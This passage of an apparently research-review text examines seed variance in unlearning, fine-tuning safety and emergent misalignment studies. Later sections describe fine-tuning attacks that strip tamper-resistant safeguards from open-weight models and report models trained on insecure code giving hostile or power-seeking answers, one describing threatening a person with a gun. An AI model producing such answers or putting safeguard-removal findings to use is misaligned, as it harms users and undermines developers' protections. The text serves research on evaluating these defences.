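The mathematical argument for the conflict doesn't work either. Rounding changes the forget loss by at most about κδ, where κ is the length of the gradient and δ is the length of the rounding error. A method that raises the forget loss a lot while moving the weights only a little must pass through steep regions, so κ may be large. Khan and Sohel infer from this that 4-bit accuracy must be high, but a high upper limit doesn't mean that the loss changes much. If the rounding error is at right angles to the gradient, the loss hardly changes, however steep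 the slope. Preserving utility may well make robustness harder to achieve, as the results for SURE also suggest, but these experiments don't establish that the two are incompatible.

### SalUn with three seeds

The scores for individual seeds show how misleading a single run can be. The first three columns of numbers give forget accuracy after simulated 4-bit rounding.

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 5508 | Average | Average retain accuracy, BF16 |
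|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn, common settings | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.519 |
| SalUn, published settings | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.581 |
| DurableUn | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

SalUn looks three times as robust as GradDiff, which scored 0.151, when SalUn is run with seed 42, but the two are practically equal when it is run with seed 123. GradDiff's score might also change with another seed, but Khan and Sohel show results from three seeds only for SalUn and DurableUn, although they say they verified their conclusion for all seven methods with three seeds.

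Error bars from full-precision runs don't show how much results vary between seeds at 4 bits. SalUn looked very stable at BF16, with forget accuracies of 0.011, 0.008 and 0.009 for the three seeds, but the same three models differed almost threefold after rounding to 4 bits.

DurableUn scored below SalUn with every seed under the common settings. If the methods were equally good, all three DurableUn runs would score below all three SalUn runs one time in 20, so the advantage is plausible but not certain. With SalUn's published settings, the advantage nearly disappears. SalUn passed with one seed and missed the cutoff by no more than 0.006 with the others. Most developers would prefer SalUn's model despite the narrow failures, because it kept more than twelve times as much retain accuracy.

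### Why every 8-bit score is zero

All the methods score exactly zero in the 8-bit simulation, including NPO, whose accuracy was 0.636 at BF16 and 0.613 at 4 bits. NPO's drop to zero suggests that the simulation broke the model, since harmless rounding would have left its accuracy near 0.636. Khan and Sohel instead conclude that 8-bit rounding errors are too small to matter.

The choice of step size probably explains this. The 4-bit simulation uses a separate step for each row, while the 8-bit simulation uses one step for all the weights, equal to the largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight were 8, the 8-bit step would be about 0.063, and every weight smaller than 0.031 would become zero. In a row whose largest weight was 0.2, the 4-bit step would be only 0.029, so the 8-bit format would be coarser than the 4-bit format for that row.

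Retain accuracy at 8 bits would show whether the model still worked, but the results include it only for BF16 and 4 bits. Tests with the bitsandbytes library support the suspicion of a fault. In the library's 8-bit format, forget accuracy was 0.110 for GA, 0.042 for SalUn, 0.071 for GradDiff and 0.045 for DurableUn. DurableUn would still pass, so the suspected fault affects the claim about 8-bit rounding more than the claim about DurableUn.

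### Adapters merged before quantization

For those tests, Khan and Sohel added the adapters to the main weights, saved the complete model in BF16 and then quantized it. This is much closer to what someone does with a downloaded model. With this procedure, the 4-bit recovery disappeared. The table gives forget accuracy.

| Method | Unmerged, simulated 4-bit | Merged, BF16 | Merged, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
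| GA | 0.262 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| SalUn | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| GradDiff | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| DurableUn | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

NF4 lowered forget accuracy for the three existing methods. The table doesn't include retain accuracy, so the drop could reflect better forgetting or general damage to the model. Merging alone, before any further quantization, raised GradDiff's forget accuracy from 0.008 to 0.043.

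Khan and Sohel acknowledge that their main result applies only to the unmerged set-up, but warn that a user can recover erased data with a one-line setting that loads the model in 4 bits. In the Transformers library, that setting defaults to FP4. They tested merged models only in NF4 and 8-bit formats, so their merged results neither support nor rule out the warning.

DurableUn can't serve as a replication of the earlier finding because it tested different conditions. Zhang and colleagues changed all the weights during unlearning, quantized complete models, and measured copied news and book text as well as answers to questions. DurableUn's main test used adapters, simulated rounding and invented authors. Its merged models don't refute the finding either. They were quantized to NF4, and Yuan and Yuan saw little text return in that format even when a great deal returned in FP4, so the format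 could explain the missing recovery. In the study by Abitante and colleagues, merged adapters did hold up under plain 4-bit rounding, with no forget-set score rising by more than 0.3 points, but ordinary unlearning was almost as stable. A more informative test would apply the same unlearning method to merged adapters and to all the weights, quantize both models to FP4, and report forget and retain accuracy for several seeds.

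## Unlearning methods compared across training seeds

SalUn's forget accuracy after 4-bit rounding varied almost threefold between three seeds, so one run is too few. An unlearning experiment uses a training seed for the original model and an unlearning seed for the run that removes the forget set from it. Researchers usually repeat only the unlearning run, starting each time from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that this can miss most of the variation.

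### Seventy-five trained image models

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on either CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, or CIFAR-20, the same photographs grouped into 20 broader classes. The models had to forget either a whole class or, on CIFAR-20, one of the original classes within a broader one. The team trained models with 75 seeds and ran each method on every trained model with ten unlearning seeds, producing 750 unlearned models for each method and forgotten class.

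Random Labels trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on those images. UNSIR damages the model with noise aimed at the forgotten class, then repairs it on retained images. SSD shrinks the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, and LFSSD is a variant of SSD. Forget accuracy here is the share of test images from the forgotten class that the model still labels correctly. The table shows how much of its variance, in squared percentage points, came from each kind of seed.

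| Method | Whole class: training | Whole class: unlearning | Part of a class: training | Part of a class: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |
| SSD, original code | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0.0 | 295.1 | 0.0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
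| LFSSD, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

When a whole class was unlearned, the training seed affected the results more than the unlearning seed did, wherever the results varied noticeably. When only part of a class was unlearned, the unlearning seed had the larger effect for Bad Teacher and Random Labels.

When unlearning whole classes, Random Labels and LFSSD had almost perfectly stable forget accuracy, perhaps only because it was always close to zero and had little room to vary. For parts of a class, it was less stable with both methods, except when LFSSD used its original code. Retain accuracy on whole classes was steady for UNSIR, Bad Teacher and Random Labels, with a standard deviation below half a point. But with the original SSD and LFSSD code, it varied far more than forget accuracy did, with standard deviations between training seeds of about 11 points for SSD and 3 for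 LFSSD.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a researcher trains I models and unlearns each of them J times. Each score is the method's long-run average, plus an effect of the training seed, plus an effect of the individual unlearning run. All J runs from one model share the same training effect, so averaging them divides only the unlearning variance by J. Averaging over I independently trained models then divides everything by I:

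variance of the average = (V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

Adding unlearning seeds cannot bring the variance below V_train / I. The next table applies the formula to UNSIR on whole classes, where V_train is 38.6 and V_unlearn is 22.9.

| Training seeds | Unlearning seeds for each | Standard deviation of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
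| 5 | 1 | 3.5 |

Two runs from two trained models are therefore more informative than ten runs from one.

The usual error bar leaves out the variation between training seeds. A researcher with one trained model would calculate a standard error of √(22.9/10), or 1.5 points, from the scatter between the ten unlearning runs. For a claim about UNSIR in general, the correct standard error is 6.4 points. With a deterministic method such as the corrected SSD, all ten runs give the same score, so the error bar is zero even though the standard deviation between training seeds is about 21 points.

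These averages combine forgotten classes with very different results. For UNSIR, the standard deviation of training variance across classes was 48, which is more than the mean, so the seed probably matters little for some classes and a lot for others.

Starting two methods from the same model helps the comparison because, if that model happens to be easy to unlearn with both, the effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. Lanyon and colleagues don't report how strongly the methods' scores correlate, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Researchers can keep the benefit and still test across training seeds by training several models with different seeds and running every method on each.

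### Dividing a compute budget

If training a model costs c_train and one unlearning run with its evaluation costs c_unlearn, the whole experiment costs I × (c_train + J × c_unlearn). Multiplying this cost by the variance of the average removes I and leaves

(V_train + V_unlearn / J) × (c_train + J × c_unlearn)

This product is smallest when

J = √((V_unlearn / V_train) × (c_train / c_unlearn))

Lanyon and colleagues round up J, the number of unlearning runs per model, and then train as many models as the budget allows. Several runs per model make sense when unlearning is noisy or training takes a lot of compute, but a deterministic unlearning method needs only one.

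For UNSIR, the paper lists 995 seconds for training and 25 for unlearning, which gives J = 5. It also states that the unlearning times include 180 seconds of evaluation, which is impossible if the total is 25. Adding the 180 seconds gives J = 2. The paper recommends an average of three runs per model for UNSIR, which fits the longer time better.

The exact number of unlearning runs per model, J, hardly matters as long as there are many training seeds. In ten hours of computing, assuming the higher compute requirement, a researcher could train 30 models and unlearn each once, or train 25 and unlearn each twice. The standard deviation would be 1.4 points either way. With ten unlearning runs per model, there would be time for only 11 models, and the standard deviation would rise to 1.9 points. With one model and 170 unlearning runs, it would be 6.2 points.

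Random Labels is an exception when it is used to unlearn parts of a class. Running it ten times on one trained model gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points, while running it once on each of five models gives 3.2 points and takes twice the compute. But a researcher can't know that a method has this property without training several models.

A researcher would need, on average, 184 trained models for UNSIR and 12 for Bad Teacher to get a 95% interval only two points wide when unlearning whole classes.

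### How a code correction changed the variance

SSD calculates a weight's importance by averaging its squared gradients over individual images. The original code averaged the gradients within each batch first and then squared the result. If two images in a batch have gradients of 3 and −3, the importance should be 9, but the original code gives 0. The importance it calculates also depends on which images share a batch, so SSD's results varied with the unlearning seed even though the method should be deterministic.

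When Lanyon and colleagues corrected this, the variation between unlearning seeds disappeared. On whole classes, however, the training variance of forget accuracy rose from 0.12 to 455, while the training variance of retain accuracy fell from 120 to 93. They write that the correction made the methods more stable across training seeds, but SSD's forget accuracy did not become more stable.

The corrected SSD may still be the better method. The team kept the settings chosen for the old code, but the correction changes the importance values those settings apply to, so retuning might restore stability. Two laboratories using different versions of the code could both report results for "SSD" with identical settings, yet their forget accuracies could differ by tens of points.

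### Five training seeds on TOFU

There is much less evidence for language models. Lanyon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's questions about invented authors with five seeds, then used the OpenUnlearning software to remove 1% of the questions, once from each model. With some methods, including gradient ascent, scores for different seeds spanned nearly the whole possible range.

Because both seeds changed in every run, this experiment can't show how much of the spread came from training. One of the two scores, forget quality, is also unstable by nature. It is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with those of a model that was never trained on it. A p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the test compares two independent samples from the same distribution. That rule doesn't apply exactly here because both models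 answer the same questions, but a wide range of p-values is still weak evidence that the unlearned models differ much between runs. The other score, model utility, doesn't have this problem, and it also varied widely with gradient ascent.

The image results show that the training seed can matter, but their variances can't serve as estimates for language models. Each image classifier started from its own random weights, while the TOFU models all started from the same pretrained Llama, so the seed affected only their fine-tuning. This took about ten minutes per model, or less than an hour for five seeds.

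Repeating training is much harder when the knowledge comes from pretraining. The WMDP benchmark tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that Zephyr-7B, the model usually tested, acquired this knowledge in its general training, and that no version has been retrained without it. Trying a new training seed would require pretraining the model again. The nearest practical substitute is to test several base models, although they differ in far more than their seeds.

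### The order of earlier training

The order of a model's training stages can affect unlearning even when the data are the same. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages that covered instruction following, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and then made the models unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger numbers mean more forgetting.

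| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was weakest when the refusals had come last (the paper's text counts 14). Most of these results come from one run per order, but chance is unlikely to explain them. With gradient ascent, forgetting was weakest in all five models when the refusals had come last, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if order made no difference.

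Training order also affected other abilities and how the methods compared. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5-14B's mathematics accuracy rose by 5.9 points if the refusals came first in training and fell by 22.5 if they came third. In Llama-3.2-1B, NPO removed more than SimNPO when the refusals came first (1.9 against 1.1) and less when they came second (0.7 against 1.5). That reversal comes from single runs, so it might not hold with another seed.

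Yu and colleagues explain the effect with linear regression, where the mathematics is simple. If D₀ is the difference between two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

D_t = (I + M)^t × D₀, with M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and X holds the inputs of the k forget examples. The correct answers cancel because they shift both models equally. In a direction where M equals 0.1, the difference grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models then can't both match the single retrained model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

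The formula holds whatever caused the initial difference. Changing the training seed also produces slightly different weights, and gradient ascent would magnify that difference too, which fits the wide spread on TOFU. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model for which they show this check, the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened. The proof covers only linear models, and neither it nor the experiments include methods that also train on the retain set, which might keep the models from diverging.

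If every experiment uses the same training order, that order shifts the results systematically, and averaging over more seeds won't remove the shift. TOFU and MUSE experiments usually start unlearning directly after fine-tuning on the forget data, which most resembles the last position in the table. A deployed model may have gone through other training in between, and the same method could then make it forget faster and do more damage elsewhere.

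### How many seeds researchers use now

Language-model benchmarks have no common practice on seeds. The closest thing to a shared standard is *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. It compared eight methods on TOFU, allowing 27 tuning trials per method, but published only one score for each method, without error bars. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, a gap too small to establish a ranking from single scores. The best of many trials is also likely to have won partly by chance. If all 27 settings were equally good, the winner would typically score about two standard deviations above its true performance on the metric used to select it.

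The project has released more than 450 model checkpoints, which save work and let researchers compare methods from the same starting point. However, all results that start from the same checkpoint depend on the same training seed.

Some recent papers repeat more runs. *BLADE* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds on TOFU and MUSE, although its MUSE runs start from the benchmark's own trained model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses three seeds on both benchmarks for its own method and two competitors. On TOFU, the overall score of its own method had a standard deviation of at most 0.010.

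*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses three unlearning seeds, but only for the chosen configuration of its own method. It concludes that the results are not an artifact of a single training draw, but unlearning seeds can't support that conclusion if every run starts from the same trained model. In image unlearning, *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) reports one seed per cell in its main CIFAR-100 comparison. On the one task checked with three seeds, the variants of its method kept their order relative to SalUn and Random Label.

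### A gain much larger than the seed variation

Some differences between methods are far too large for unlearning seeds to explain. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose CLReg, an extra training term that pushes apart a model's internal representations of forget and retain examples. They tested SimNPO with and without CLReg on TOFU, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The score combines forgetting and utility, and the best possible score is 1.

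| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| Gain | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

The average gain of 0.100 is about thirty times its standard deviation of 0.003. (The paper instead compares the gain with the standard deviation of either version, but those are about 0.002 and 0.005, so the ratios are nearer 50 and 20.) A single run of each version would have been enough to tell which scored higher.

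The paper calls these training seeds, but all the runs started from a public checkpoint, so the seeds affected only the unlearning. Other results in the paper suggest that the gain is uncertain by more than 0.003. In the main comparison, the same two methods scored 0.713 and 0.787, a gain of only 0.073. Tang and Khanna attribute the different scores to their later use of the public checkpoints. In another test from those checkpoints, the scores were 0.724 and 0.807. CLReg did better every time, but its advantage varied much more between these comparisons than across the three seeds.

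Some of CLReg's repeatable gain may come from gibberish, which the score counts as successful forgetting. At the strength used here, CLReg often made the model answer forget-set questions with gibberish. A classifier gave the answers an average probability of 0.585 of being clean text, compared with 0.868 for SimNPO alone. At a weaker setting, the text was slightly cleaner than SimNPO's and the gain was still 0.078, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on gibberish.

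## Harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, repeated with other seeds

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, for example to adapt it to one company's customer service. This can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contain nothing harmful. As with unlearning, the result depends on random choices such as the order of the examples, so one fine-tuned model may not be typical of the models that the same data and settings produce.

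### Five seeds on harmless data

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and leaving out anything related to safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset for five epochs with each of five seeds. After each epoch, they tested the model on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The score is the share of requests the model fulfilled, so a higher score is worse.

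All four combinations made the models substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored between 0.73 and 0.82.

That range seems to come from the tests at a temperature of 0.7, where random sampling of replies adds to the effect of the training seed. Sampling alone would rarely produce a 9-point range across five scores on 440 requests. But this was the widest range in the study, so the seed usually mattered less.

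### Large effects and small ones

A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. If a researcher fine-tuned one model and compared it with the original, the result would usually be within 8 points of the average. An increase of 20 or 30 points would therefore be obvious from a single run. The main finding is more reliable than a single-run result because it held for four combinations of model and dataset, each averaged over five seeds.

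Comparisons between fine-tuned models are much less certain. With one run on each of two datasets, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a gap of 5 points would be very weak evidence that the datasets have different effects. With five runs on each, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 points.

Temperature has a small effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with only one Llama model might have reached a different conclusion, because the ranges for the two temperatures overlap. Their warning is too pessimistic if the researcher tests the same model at both temperatures, because most of the seed's effect then cancels out, as it can when two unlearning methods start from the same model. Sampling noise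 remains, so a difference of a point or two would still need repeated tests.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether training for more epochs does more harm. Fraser and colleagues cite one earlier study that found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, and another that found harm generally increased. In the five-seed experiment, the average score rose or stayed level in all four combinations. If the earlier studies trained only one model per setting, as is common, different seeds could explain their different results.

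### Limits that more seeds don't remove

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did not show the same increase in harm. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca with five seeds, at a cost of $17.42 per run. The resulting models were safer on average than the original, though their scores varied a lot. OpenAI's training log lists a check against its usage policies, so the company may add its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

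The team also trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, again with five seeds. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, so the content or format of the answers seems to do more damage than fine-tuning itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the increase could come from the models learning to answer questions at all, rather than from a loss of refusal training. Every run started from the same two models, so consistent results across runs don't rule this out.

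A model can also fulfil a request without giving a harmful reply. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its replies to hate-speech requests changed little. Mistral's replies became clearly more toxic.

### A defence trained twice

Variation between runs makes a comparison less reliable when the test is small. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined two existing defences, Vaccine and Booster, which a provider applies before customers can fine-tune a model. They trained Llama-2-7B with each defence alone and with both together, fine-tuned the protected models on harmful examples, and asked each model ten harmful questions. They trained the combined version twice with identical settings and no fixed seed.

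| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, one run | 20% | 0.315 | 72.0 |
| Combined, other run | 40% | 0.329 | 81.0 |
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 | 69.5 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 | 82.0 |

The resilience score combines refusals with a keyword measure of harm. It differed by 9 points between the two identical runs and by 12.5 points across the three defences in the main comparison. Each refused question adds 2.5 points, so a difference of two refusals accounts for 5 of the 9 points. With only ten questions, even the gap between 20% and 50% refusals would arise by chance about one time in three.

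Akram and colleagues acknowledge this and do not rank the defences by resilience. Their moderation scores, which come from an OpenAI filter for harmful content, give somewhat better evidence. The identical runs differed by 0.014, while both other defences scored at least 0.07 worse than either run. But two runs are too few to show how much this score usually varies.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

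Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to build in safeguards that resist such fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, using the models and code their creators had released.

RepNoise's developers had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack with five seeds. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original measurements were sound. But in some settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. In every attack on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated this way, at least one run recovered most of the knowledge that the safeguard was supposed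 to remove.

An average over seeds is a reasonable summary when the concern is that ordinary users will weaken a model by accident. An attacker, however, can repeat the fine-tuning and keep whichever run works, so the worst run matters most for a claim about security. The number of runs determines how rare a failure the test is likely to detect. If an attack breaks a safeguard in one run out of five, a developer who tests one run would miss the failure 80% of the time, and a developer who tests five would miss it 33% of the time (0.8^5). A developer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

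Averages over different attacks can hide failures too. TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach. An attack method that largely defeated the safeguard accounted for only 2 of the 28, so it hardly affected the average.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library and kept the same settings, the attacks generally succeeded more consistently. Small changes to the training settings had a similar effect. Some of the apparent resistance therefore depended on how the developers had carried out the attack, and running the original code with more seeds would not have revealed this.

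These tests varied the attack's seed but not the safeguard's. The developers released only one or two finished models for each method, so the results don't show whether training the safeguard again would produce a stronger or weaker one. Akram's two runs, by contrast, repeated both the defence and the attack.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in the paper. Some of those attacks succeeded when Qi and colleagues repeated them with other seeds.

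The disagreement extends beyond these two methods. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other researchers' tests the best safeguards withstand several hundred. Different seeds can explain only part of this gap, because outside testers also choose different attacks.

### Emergent misalignment and the choice of questions

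Fine-tuning a model on harmful data about one narrow subject can change its behaviour on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Selecting questions this way resembles publishing the best of many runs, because some questions will be chosen only because the model happened to answer them badly.

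Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o again and found the same effect at a lower rate. On the eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a version trained on secure code. The drop from 20% could mean that the original selection was partly lucky, but differences in training or scoring could also explain it.

Some of the difference between the two sets of questions is real. In the new experiment, the alignment score (out of 100) fell by 11.7 points on the eight questions and by 6.5 on the 48. The effect also varied widely among the eight. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score by 32.1 points on the question about the model's wish, but by only 2.6 on the one in which the user mentioned being bored.

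### Twelve open models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, violence and power-seeking, so that their results would not depend on a few questions. Each model completed every sentence three times at a temperature of 1.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. One sentence began with a friend's betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

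They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. The gap between the two versions' scores separates the effect of insecure code from the damage any fine-tuning might do. They did this with two seeds on open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. In the table, a positive number means insecure code made the model worse, and p is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions had the same true average.

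| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
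| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |
| Five other models | −1.46 to +0.29 (all p > 0.05) | −0.48 to +0.35 (all p > 0.05) | No effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | No result | None |

Of the 11 models with results for both seeds, two showed the effect with both, three with only one and six with neither. The twelfth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no effect with seed 100 but has no result for seed 200. Schreiber and Goldstein count it as unaffected in their summary table but not in their text.

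### Significant with one seed but not the other

Llama-3.1-70B's gap with seed 100 was 0.99, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but the Llama measurement was less precise and its p-value of 0.051 was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The results therefore don't show that the effect disappeared with one of the seeds, although the label "inconsistent" suggests that it did.

To find out whether two seeds gave different results, one has to test the difference between them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is 2.06 − 0.99 = 1.07. A gap of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the other gap has the same standard error, the difference has a standard error of

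√(0.51² + 0.51²) = 0.72

The difference is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the seed had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives about 49% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 7% for Qwen3-30B-Base. None of the three differences establishes that the seed mattered.

Mixed results are common even when an effect is real and equally strong with every seed. If two seeds are tested and each test has a 70% chance of detecting the effect, both results will be significant 49% of the time, only one 42% of the time, and neither 9% of the time.

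The best evidence of a seed effect comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. It became slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. Its two gaps differ by 0.70, or about 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With 11 models to compare, one such result is suggestive but not conclusive. DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent, had a larger difference between seeds (1.36) than any of the three inconsistent models.

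Some of the uncertainty comes from missing data. On a scale from 0 to 10, a comparison of two versions with 720 completions each can't have a standard error much above 0.26. The standard error for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 works out at about 1.1, which implies that at least one of the two versions had no more than about 45 usable completions. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions they classified as code, and this model may have produced many of them.

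### What two seeds can establish

Luck in sampling the completions is unlikely to explain the findings for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, because both seeds gave significant results in the same direction. If insecure and secure code produced equally aligned models, both seeds would show significant harm from insecure code only about 0.06% of the time (0.025²). Across 12 models, the chance of even one such result would be below 1%.

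However, these p-values apply only to the particular models trained. They show that one insecure-code model is worse than one secure-code model, but not how much the next pair would differ, and two seeds provide very little information about that. A 95% interval based on two results extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the average, compared with 4.3 for three results and 2.8 for five. Qwen3-235B's gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 are almost the same, yet the interval for their average runs from −0.1 to 2.3.

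Pooling the models gives a narrower interval but requires assuming that the gap varies equally between seeds in all 11. Under that assumption, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.53, and an average over two seeds is uncertain by about 0.8 in either direction. By this measure, four models clearly became worse: the two consistent ones, plus Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The assumption is doubtful, because the number of usable completions differed so much. It would also make GPT-OSS-20B's gap of −0.97 look real, which would mean that insecure code had improved that model. Still, "2 of 12" is the number of models that passed a strict rule, and more could easily be susceptible.

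The number of models that score significantly worse also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 did. This is less surprising, since bad medical advice is close to the test's questions about harm and safety.

They also found that fine-tuning on insecure code affected larger models more, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o. The correlation uses the average gap rather than the labels, so it avoids the problem of near misses at the cutoff. But it depends largely on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. They found consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. This can't be a general threshold for emergent misalignment, because other researchers have produced it in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

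### Early stopping and a lower learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid most emergent misalignment by ending training sooner. They saved copies of each model during about 40 training steps and looked for the latest copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven combinations of model and seed with a significant effect, this copy had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of them.

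The right step at which to stop fine-tuning can depend on the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with seed 100, but with seed 200 it was step 12, when the model had learned only 75% of the task.

A copy counted as safe if its p-value was at least 0.05, but this does not show that it was unharmed. By that rule, Llama-3.1-70B's final model with seed 100 would count as safe, despite a gap of almost a full point. Searching backwards from the end also adds to the risk of error, because each extra test is another chance to miss a real effect. If a real effect is present in the last four copies and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, at least one of the four will look safe 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4). Testing the chosen copy again on new sentences would catch many of these mistakes.

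Early stopping may also hide the behaviour without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told them to be malicious, evil or insecure. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with the "evil" prompt, giving misaligned answers 45% of the time after early stopping, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

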